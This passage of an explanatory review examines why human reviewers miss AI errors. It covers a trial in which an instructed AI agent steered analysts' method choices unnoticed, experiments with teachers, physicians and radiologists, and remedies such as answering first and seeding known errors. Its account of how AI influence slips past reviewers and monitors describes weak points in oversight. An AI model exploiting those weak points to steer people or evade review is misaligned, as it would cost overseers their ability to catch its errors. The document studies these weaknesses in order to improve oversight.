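| How to compare farms | Compare changes over time in farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Only those that joined | The cooperative's full membership |
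| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | Larger producers more heavily |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | Close it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions. Because the favoured option was random, agreement with the agent would average 50% if it had no influence. If the agent had picked the option itself, agreement would have been hard to interpret, since experts and AI models learn from many of the same textbooks and may prefer the same methods.

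On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. We can estimate the agent's influence by supposing that an analyst copies it on a share *f* of decisions and makes the rest independently, agreeing with it on half of those. Total agreement is then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2, which equals 86% when *f* is 72%. Equivalently, Herdagdelen and colleagues report that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

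KIberblick reports that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Switching was 53 percentage points less common when the agent agreed with them, so ordinary second thoughts explain little of it. The 60% figure probably comes from a minority of the decisions, because in 77% of all decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of all decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

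Both options were defensible, so the trial measures deference, not missed errors. An analyst with no strong preference between two sound methods loses no accuracy by accepting a suggestion, and may sensibly save the effort for questions with a right answer. The 60% figure also doesn't show how often analysts would abandon a correct method for a wrong one. An agent arguing honestly for a wrong method would have had a weaker case, which the analysts might have noticed.

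According to 新智元, each choice could still change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agent's four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

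The agent's preference about the recommendation itself had a weaker effect. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend the option it favoured, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.069). An analyst could therefore make the final decision independently and still reach the conclusion that the agent's earlier advice had led to. Someone who reviewed only the recommendation would find it consistent with the analysis and would have no obvious reason to ask who had chosen the methods.

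### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

KIberblick interprets this in its headline as experts following the agent without noticing. Some may have, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. People asked to justify a method usually give reasons for it without saying where they first heard them, so an analyst who found an argument convincing could repeat it in good faith and fairly regard the decision as their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

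The difference may not matter much to an organisation that relies on such accounts. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Participants who always followed the agent were also as confident in their recommendations as everyone else, so their confidence would not have identified them.

Experts can misreport what influences their judgement, even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price influenced their valuations as strongly as it did those of students. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

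### Better work, with less independence

The agent also seems to have helped. The research team recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without the agent. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports how the two groups compared.

| | Without the agent (11 people) | With the agent (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 55% | 6% |
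| Median time | 90 minutes | 65 minutes |

The percentages correspond to six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but the comparison was not randomized. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in skill, working habits or how seriously they take a paid study, so the agent's true effect could be much smaller. Better work with the agent also does not show that analysts caught any of its mistakes.

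If the improvement is even partly real, telling analysts to always resist the agent would be poor advice. To regain independence on questions where either answer is acceptable, they would risk bringing back the coding errors the agent prevents. Deference does deprive the organisation of a second opinion. This loss becomes serious when many people consult the same model, because ten analysts who agree might then offer little more evidence than one. In a separate check, an agent with no assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of its runs. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that teams using one model could reach a false consensus, and that AI safety reviews could become less independent for the same reason.

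The 86% may not hold in everyday work. Herdagdelen and colleagues told the agent to take a side, whereas an ordinary agent may mention both options or raise neither. They used a single task with synthetic data, in a field new to the participants. People who know a subject well might have firmer views about what to measure. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. None of this seems likely to account for an effect of 72 points, although a more balanced agent could well have produced a smaller one.

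### Teachers and the AI label

The trial had no group that worked with a human colleague, so it can't show whether the analysts would have followed a person just as readily. An experiment with teachers included that comparison, and this time the advice was wrong. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI grading system.

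The mistake was easy to find because a list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct. Four were correct in the harsh version, for a fair mark of 8, and only one in the lenient version, for a fair mark of 2. Each teacher saw one version and entered the mark they thought the exercise deserved.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
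|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

A teacher who left the mark unchanged would have been 3 points away from the fair one. So on average, teachers left about half the error uncorrected in the harsh version and more than half in the lenient version, although they had everything they needed to correct it. Most of this was not specific to AI, since it also happened when the mark supposedly came from a colleague. Some teachers may have had their own ideas about a fair mark, but Goulas and colleagues found similar results when they moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

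The AI label made a further difference only when the mark was too harsh. Goulas and colleagues estimate that it increased the remaining error by 22%, or 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by 0.2 points, about 14%, so the effect is real but modest. For lenient marks, the interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which is too wide to rule out an effect of the same size. A combined analysis provides better evidence of a difference, since the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks.

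It is unclear why a harsh mark should be more persuasive when it comes from an AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to beliefs about the grader's ability, and suggest that strictness looks like a sign of competence. Their account is hard to follow because they also report that teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

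The result suggests that "trust in AI" should not be treated as a single quantity that training should raise or lower. Teachers were sceptical of AI grading in general, and on average slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all, but they still left more of its harsh errors in place. A reviewer's attitude to AI may therefore be a poor guide to which of its mistakes they will correct. If the pattern held in safety work, an AI label would make reviewers slower to release a harmless action that an AI had wrongly blocked, and would have no clear effect on whether they stopped a dangerous one. But the experiment is weak evidence about safety work, because each teacher judged one invented exercise, no real student was affected, and the incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity.

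### Doctors and an AI that stopped working

The teachers could count the correct answers, but a doctor usually has to work out from the evidence that an AI is wrong, and may first have to notice that it has become less reliable. A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested this with 48 physicians and an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the results.

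As the researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so, and the other 30 still did not report a decline.

If reliability here means the share of cases the AI got right, physicians appear to have overridden the AI too often while it was good and not often enough once it had failed. At the start, a physician who accepted every answer would have scored 90%. Physicians actually scored 81%, so harmful overrides outnumbered correct ones by about nine in every hundred cases. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians had to reject its answer to make a correct diagnosis. They diagnosed correctly in about 58% of cases.

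The last block was also harder because the researchers had deliberately mismatched what physicians heard with what they saw on the screen. Some physicians might have misjudged those cases even without AI. Neely's summary gives no unaided score for them, so we can't tell how many of the 42% who went wrong would have been right without it. In addition, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice, though an abrupt failure should, if anything, have been easier to notice than a gradual one.

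The trial also tested the common remedy of having people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. One group of physicians did this and gained nothing overall. In the last block, where the AI was wrong every time and physicians were free to ignore it, this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. A 13-point gap between two small groups is weak evidence that answering first does harm, and the mismatched cues may have given physicians a wrong first impression that they then kept. But these figures show no sign of the benefit that the method should bring.

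*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* similarly reports that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. It recommends showing physicians how uncertain the advice is and teaching them a system's limitations before they use it.

### Skill, experience and training

More experienced professionals might be safer than the average participant in these experiments, but the available comparisons don't clearly show it. IT之家 reports that in the Anthropic trial, none of research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed any difference that wasn't large. In the experiment by Goulas and colleagues, teaching experience made no significant difference, and the AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with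 technology. These group differences are also uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that the staff who know most about AI will be the best at checking it.

In radiology, computer assistance may harm the performance of the most skilled readers the most. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious-looking areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Readers may take the absence of a mark as reassurance and examine an area less closely than they would have without the software.

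This study is more informative than the heart-sound figures because it also measured the same professionals unaided. It also shows how averages can mislead, since a tool can help most readers and still cause the best ones to miss some findings that only they would have detected. But six readers are very few. If the researchers identified the best readers from the same unaided readings, some of the decline may be chance, because people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. Computer-aided detection is also narrower than current AI systems that describe or interpret a whole scan.

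Training in how AI works is another possible protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in the summer of 2025 with physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to spot a language model's errors and maintain independent judgement. They then diagnosed six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The suggestions were all sound for half of the physicians, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

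AI-Rx reports that the physicians still anchored on the flawed suggestions, and concludes that training does not prevent the problem. The trial's design doesn't quite support that conclusion. It can show that physicians remained vulnerable after 20 hours of training, but every participant had taken the course, so it can't show how much worse they would have done without it. Some gap between the groups was also to be expected even if physicians had ignored every flawed suggestion, because the comparison group had the help of correct ones.

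### Where professional correction does work

The best sign that expertise helps comes from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study of data-science work. Twenty professionals thought aloud as they worked through a large US company's hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Participants who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the assessment as a result.

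This doesn't contradict the Anthropic trial, because the two tasks require different things from an expert. Experts can use technical knowledge to spot an invalid solution. When the choice of method is defensible, there is no error to spot, and an analyst has to think of the alternative before they can weigh it. Expertise may therefore protect people fairly well against work that breaks the rules of their field, but much less well against a one-sided case for something those rules allow. The evidence that it protects against invalid work is still thin, because the sample was only twenty people and explaining their thinking aloud may have made them more careful than they would be in their normal work.

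The experts' caution also took time. An employer who counts completed tasks will see the people who checked the agent's work as slower, and may push them to delegate more. Professionals need time as well as knowledge to correct AI, which is one reason to be wary of applying results from a research session to someone who approves AI output all day.

Colonoscopy is a well-documented case of professionals and AI working well together, but there the AI makes up for doctors' lapses of attention rather than doctors correcting the AI. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials which concluded that doctors find more polyps when AI assists them. The AI draws attention to something the doctor might have overlooked, and the doctor can then look at it directly. This doesn't show that the doctor would find a polyp the AI had missed, and the mammography results are a reason to check whether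 they would.

Of these studies, the teachers' experiment comes closest to measuring how much professionals correct AI errors. Even with the AI label, teachers removed roughly half of a harsh error, though they had a checklist that made the right answer plain. Physicians in the heart-sound trial worked under much worse conditions and also rejected a wrong answer more often than not. So professionals do correct AI, and an organisation can reasonably expect some benefit from their review when they can check a specific output against evidence they understand. These experiments give much less reason to rely on professionals to notice that a whole system has stopped working, or that it has been steering a series of reasonable choices in one direction.

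## Why do reviewers miss AI errors, and what helps them?

Professionals leave many AI errors in place even when they know how to correct them, so hiring experts is not enough. Research suggests four other causes: the AI's answer influences the reviewer's own judgement, its wrong outputs look no different from its right ones, errors become too rare to keep people alert, and people often make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

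### A displayed answer pulls judgement towards it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. One likely mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and adjust it too little.

Automation bias can make people follow wrong advice or miss problems that the system fails to flag. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, measured both effects in 80 students using a simplified flight simulation. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Over 100 events, it failed to flag six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate, yet they followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without the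 aid. The aid still raised the average number of correct responses from 83.7 to 88.7, so measuring only overall performance would not have revealed the problem.

Experience partly protects reviewers from missing AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

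| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap probably comes from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones hurting. But that help can't explain why the least experienced radiologists read only one in five mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

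The most direct remedy is to show reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, quotations without a verdict helped inexperienced raters and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. One reason may be that a rater can compare a sentence with a quotation in seconds, whereas checking a long chain of reasoning may take as long as redoing the work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

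However, showing reviewers more of the AI's work sometimes helps. *AI Watchdog* also cites research in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers, but complete solutions reduced it more. A complete solution may give the reviewer more to check.

There is less evidence that showing reviewers the best case for each side helps. When Jain and colleagues showed raters AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts, accuracy did not clearly change. This format keeps the AI from endorsing one answer, but reviewers must still choose between two persuasive texts, one of which argues for the wrong answer.

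### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach, called a cognitive forcing function, shows people the verdict but makes them think first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a hasty judgement.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an influential test of this idea online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. They had help from a simulated AI, which suggested a replacement and recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

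| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing prevented some of the mistakes that wrong AI suggestions caused, without lowering overall accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants in the forcing conditions still did much worse than people with no AI. The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

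*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements about three invented crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI gave the wrong rating in one case. In that case, 66.2% of the people who made their judgment before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's rating first.

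After seeing the AI's rating, only 43.2% of the people who had answered first gave the right final answer, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the rating from the start. This difference could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer cases, gave the same result. When shown the AI's wrong ratings, 31.3% of those who had answered first and 29.5% of the others got all three affected cases right.

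Few people adopted the AI's wrong rating. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI, 32 gave the right rating and 32 chose "medium". Counting how often reviewers accept wrong advice would therefore have missed most of the wrong ratings.

Other tests of forcing have had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted defendants' behaviour before trial most accurately when they answered both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The interventions did least for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. The heart-sound trial also found no benefit from answering first.

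Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's output seems to protect their initial judgement much better than their final one. An organisation could therefore record the reviewer's initial answer and have someone else settle any disagreement with the AI. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, with an outside auditor or committee making the final decision. Whoever settles the disagreement still needs a way to tell which answer is right.

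### Confidence does not mark the wrong cases

An obvious way to settle disagreements, or to choose which cases a person should see, is to use the AI's confidence. Whether this works depends on calibration and discrimination, two properties that are easy to confuse. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

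Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | Yes | 50% |
| B | 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | Yes | 74% |
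| C | 99% on the 70 right answers, 98% on the 30 wrong ones | No | 100% |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. A reviewer who checks the less confident half of model B's answers will see 25 of the 30 errors. Model C is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who knew its pattern of overconfidence could find every error.

A developer can improve calibration by rescaling a model's confidence scores, but this doesn't change discrimination if the scores stay in the same order. That is why Xu and colleagues could match an AI's confidence to its accuracy and still miss most of the cases where people would have helped.

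Even good discrimination doesn't guarantee that routing will work. Model B was right on 25 of its 50 less confident answers, so giving those questions to a person helps only if the person gets more than 25 right.

Other signals, such as disagreement from a second model, could replace the AI's confidence. But disagreement won't reveal errors that both models make, and Shi and colleagues found that two leading models tended to fail on the same items.

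The reviewer's own confidence has worked better, at least for labelling photographs. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a rule that chooses between the human's and the AI's answers by weighing how confident each is. Among pairs whose errors did not overlap too much, the rule was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 78.4% for always following the AI. That result leaves out the pairs least likely to benefit. The average gain rose from 2.1 to 5.8 points as the difference between the human's and the AI's ability to discriminate grew. The method saves no labour, because a person must judge every case. Guo, Wu and Yiu also warn that overconfident language models, which rarely report low confidence, violate the method's assumptions.

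A third option is to divide work between the human and the AI by type of task. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, the business professor Gérard Cachon argues that knowing which tasks an AI handles reliably is a valuable skill. A radiologist who knows which conditions the AI reads well can delegate those and concentrate on the rest. This approach requires the AI's weaknesses to be stable and familiar. When Shi and colleagues had a language model route questions using patterns from an earlier study, the routing did no better than the AI alone.

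Organisations could also send people the cases where they can check an answer faster than they could work it out themselves. The research on explanations makes this approach plausible, but the outputs that are hardest to check would get no human review.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

As AI improves, reviewers see fewer errors, and research on visual search suggests that they will then miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic result from Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches, and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

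Training does not remove this low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and it has proved hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

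The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. But rarity can also make people report too many targets. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* explains that which of these happens can depend on whether people learn after each case if they were right. Many reviewers of AI output never get this feedback, so an organisation should measure false alarms as well as misses.

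This evidence is indirect because searching an image is different from reading an agent's commands. The students in Skitka's simulation are a closer comparison because they relied on an automated aid. They underestimated the aid, believing on average that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%, but they still missed far more of the events it didn't flag than students who worked without it. Telling reviewers that an AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to keep them alert.

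### The cost of careful inspection

Careful checking takes effort, and reviewers have less reason to make that effort when they expect to find no errors. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by Cachon and Hamsa Bastani that oversight therefore becomes more expensive as AI improves.

Suppose that a careful check takes effort that a reviewer values at 50 cents and always reveals any error, and that the employer pays a reward for each correct final answer. If the AI is wrong on one case in 10, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a reward by 10 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on one case in 1,000, the reward must be at least $500, and the employer has to pay it on almost every case because almost every answer is right even without checking.

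Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation may rationally delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Wharton reports that they also suggest making AI predictably strong on some tasks and weak on others, so that people know where to look for errors.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If *p* is the AI's error rate and pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes that pay only for accuracy might slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. Spot checks of real work don't avoid the problem, because a randomly chosen case will rarely contain an error.

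### Seeded errors and targeted bonuses

Yin and colleagues propose seeded errors, known faults placed among real cases. Suppose a share *s* of cases contain a seeded error and the reviewer earns a bonus *b* for each one they correct. Careful checking is then worthwhile whenever *s* × *b* is at least the cost of the check. If 5% of cases contain seeded errors, a $10 bonus covers the 50-cent cost of checking, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. The employer expects to pay about 50 cents per case in bonuses.

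Seeding might also reduce the low-prevalence effect, since reviewers would see an error in at least one case in 20. But seeding works only if reviewers can't recognise a seeded error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering a correct output or reusing one of the AI's past mistakes. Altered outputs are easy to produce in quantity but may look artificial. Past mistakes are realistic but limited in number, and may not resemble those of a newer model. The organisation must also prevent any seeded error that a reviewer misses from taking effect.

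The main weakness of this proposal is that it hasn't been tested on real reviewers. Yin and colleagues tested it on polling and protein data with simulated reviewers who responded to pay exactly as the model assumes, so the reported budget savings of 70% to 80% don't show how people would behave. People may need less pay to motivate them if they care about their reputation or the consequences of a mistake. They may also miss an error even when they are trying hard to find it, and a bonus won't necessarily fix that.

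Some evidence from human studies supports directing bonuses at the cases where checking matters most. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) compared fixed bonuses with bonuses that varied with how much human judgement was likely to add. The variable bonuses improved the combined performance of people and AI, but also increased mental effort and reduced the number of tasks people completed. An employer copying the scheme would have to estimate each person's accuracy and effort, both of which are hard to observe.

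Motivation also matters in visual search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both motivation and false feedback reduced misses, which suggests that some misses are avoidable. However, an organisation could hardly mislead its reviewers about their performance for long.

### Personal accountability

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers check more carefully when they are personally responsible for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

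The researchers looked for this second pattern after the experiment, and it may only show that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check more. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer's sincere report of having checked is weak evidence that they did.

*Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-assisted hiring, similarly found little sign that responsibility led to more checking. Participants responsible for the decision clicked on detailed information 14.5 times on average, compared with 12.5 in the control group. Those warned about system errors clicked 22.1 times. However, clicking on more information does not necessarily mean catching more errors, and behaviour within each group varied widely.

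*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a result more favourable to accountability. In the study, 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was 60% reliable made more errors than those whose aid was 80% reliable, but holding students accountable eliminated this difference. Together, these small studies suggest that naming someone as responsible does little unless it changes how they work.

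### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Even an attentive and well-paid reviewer can't correct errors that they would also have made. Let *e*<sub>H</sub> and *e*<sub>M</sub> be the shares of cases that the human and the AI get wrong. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same cases. Then:

share both get wrong = *e*<sub>H</sub>*e*<sub>M</sub> + *ρ*√[*e*<sub>H</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>H</sub>)*e*<sub>M</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>M</sub>)]

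The complementarity potential is the smaller of the two error rates minus this share, so it falls steadily as *ρ* rises. In the earlier example of 100 software changes, *ρ* is about 0.30 and the potential is 12 points. The potential would fall to zero if *ρ* rose to 0.84.

A perfect chooser could use all of this potential, but a real one has less to go on. Guo, Wu and Yiu consider rules that see only the two parties' answers and their confidence. Their theorem says that, on yes-or-no questions, some rule of this kind can beat the better party if and only if *ρ* is below a threshold *ρ**. They give this approximation for parties of similar accuracy who do little better than chance:

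*ρ** ≈ (*a*<sub>low</sub> − *a*<sub>high</sub> + *a*<sub>high</sub>*a*<sub>low</sub>) / (1 − *a*<sub>low</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>high</sub> is the accuracy of the better party and *a*<sub>low</sub> that of the other. At or above the threshold, no rule based on answers and confidence does better than always following the better party. The theorem assumes that each party's evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread whether the true answer is yes or no, and that confidence reflects the strength of that evidence.

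When a reviewer and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Always following the more accurate of the two gives the right answer in a certain share of these cases, and a rule for choosing between them must do better than that to be useful. As their errors overlap more, disagreements become rarer, and a larger share of them occur when neither has strong evidence, so confidence is a weaker guide to who is right.

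Guo, Wu and Yiu compared this prediction with data on 4,000 human-AI pairs that had sorted photographs into 16 categories. An extension of the theorem puts the threshold for that task at about 0.19. Pairs below it gained 4.2 points on average over their better member, while pairs at or above it gained 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The formula should not be used to set a numerical limit for oversight. When both parties have the same accuracy *a*, it simplifies to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which exceeds 1 once they are more than about 62% accurate. No correlation can exceed 1, so above that accuracy the formula sets no limit. Guo, Wu and Yiu illustrate the theorem with two parties who are 80% accurate and give a threshold of 0.8, but their formula gives 3.2. They note that at higher accuracy the threshold also depends on how well each party's confidence distinguishes its right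 answers from its wrong ones.

The reasoning about disagreements is more useful and helps explain the poor routing results on oversight tasks. The figures published by Xu and colleagues imply an error correlation of about 0.29, and those from Shi and colleagues imply about 0.39. But the AI was right in 76% of disagreements in the first study, compared with 55% in the second. Routing was therefore much harder in the first study, even though errors overlapped less, because the AI was so much more accurate than the raters.

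### Combining answers and discussing them

The theorem covers only ways of combining existing answers. If the AI and the engineer both mark a software change "safe", no sensible way of combining their answers will reject it. But if they discuss the change, the engineer might ask about a missing test result, the AI might find that the test never ran, and both might change their minds because of this new evidence. Guo, Wu and Yiu explicitly exclude such exchanges, so their theorem doesn't establish whether discussion helps. Discussion can also do harm, because an AI that argues well for a wrong answer can persuade a reviewer who was right.

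Reviewers who combine the AI's view with their own can also make the mistake of counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor and an AI each start from even odds and put the chance of a disease at 70%. If their evidence is independent, the combined probability is about 84%. If both relied on the same shadow on a scan, the probability is still 70%, and the AI's agreement gives the doctor no reason to be more confident.

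*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states the dilemma in general terms. It proves that on yes-or-no questions, a rule whose result always lies between the two forecasts can't beat the better forecast on any given case. Doing better requires going beyond both forecasts, as the doctor did, which is justified only if the forecasts rest on at least partly separate evidence.

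*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* models what happens when people ignore this overlap. Informative advice can then make their decisions worse, which would not happen to an ideal reasoner. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a sufficiently capable one improves them.

Wharton describes a study by Alex Moehring and colleagues that found signs of double-counting among hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those with its help did no better on average than those without it. They gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and also failed to account for the fact that they and the AI were using some of the same information. Double-counting can therefore occur even in people who are reluctant to follow the AI.

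The natural remedy is to give the person and the AI different information. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the reviewer lacks may be a better partner than the most accurate one. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) gives a related condition for numerical predictions. When the person's and the AI's errors are positively correlated, using the AI's prediction is guaranteed to improve on the person alone only if the AI is accurate enough, and the person's prediction noisy enough, to offset the correlation. An AI can therefore help more easily when its errors overlap less with the person's. Hemmer and colleagues showed that separate information can raise complementarity potential, but reviewers must still turn that potential into better decisions.

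### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they preserve or increase correct human judgements where the AI is wrong.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence in favour | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the person's answer before showing the AI's, and keep it | Two randomized experiments on judging guilt | Someone must still settle disagreements |
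| 2 | Show evidence without a verdict | Randomized comparison in fact-checking | One task, and no benefit once raters had practice |
| 3 | Route cases by confidence | Gains in fact-checking and image labelling | Almost no gain on broader oversight tasks |
| 4 | Make people think first, but let them revise | A clear reduction in harm in one experiment | Several later tests found no benefit |
| 5 | Target bonuses at the cases where people can add most | Better combined performance in one experiment | More effort, fewer completed tasks |
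| 6 | Give the person and the AI different information | Higher potential in an experiment, supported by theory | Little evidence of better final decisions |
| 7 | Make reviewers personally accountable | Fewer errors in one small experiment | No significant effect on pilots |
| 8 | Pay bonuses for catching seeded errors | Mathematical argument and simulation | No test with human reviewers of AI |
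| 9 | Present the best case for each side | Little beyond its plausibility | No clear gain in fact-checking |

Seeded errors are worth trying despite their low rank, because they are the only remedy here that also lets the organisation measure its effect. The organisation knows where it planted the errors, so it can count how many its reviewers catch.

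## When is a human veto worth having?

A reviewer can make decisions less accurate overall and still make them safer, because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Someone who stops two sabotaged software releases but wrongly blocks three harmless ones has added more mistakes than they removed, yet may have prevented a disaster. So evidence that people add little accuracy doesn't by itself show that they add little safety, which also depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a mistaken override.

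### The break-even point

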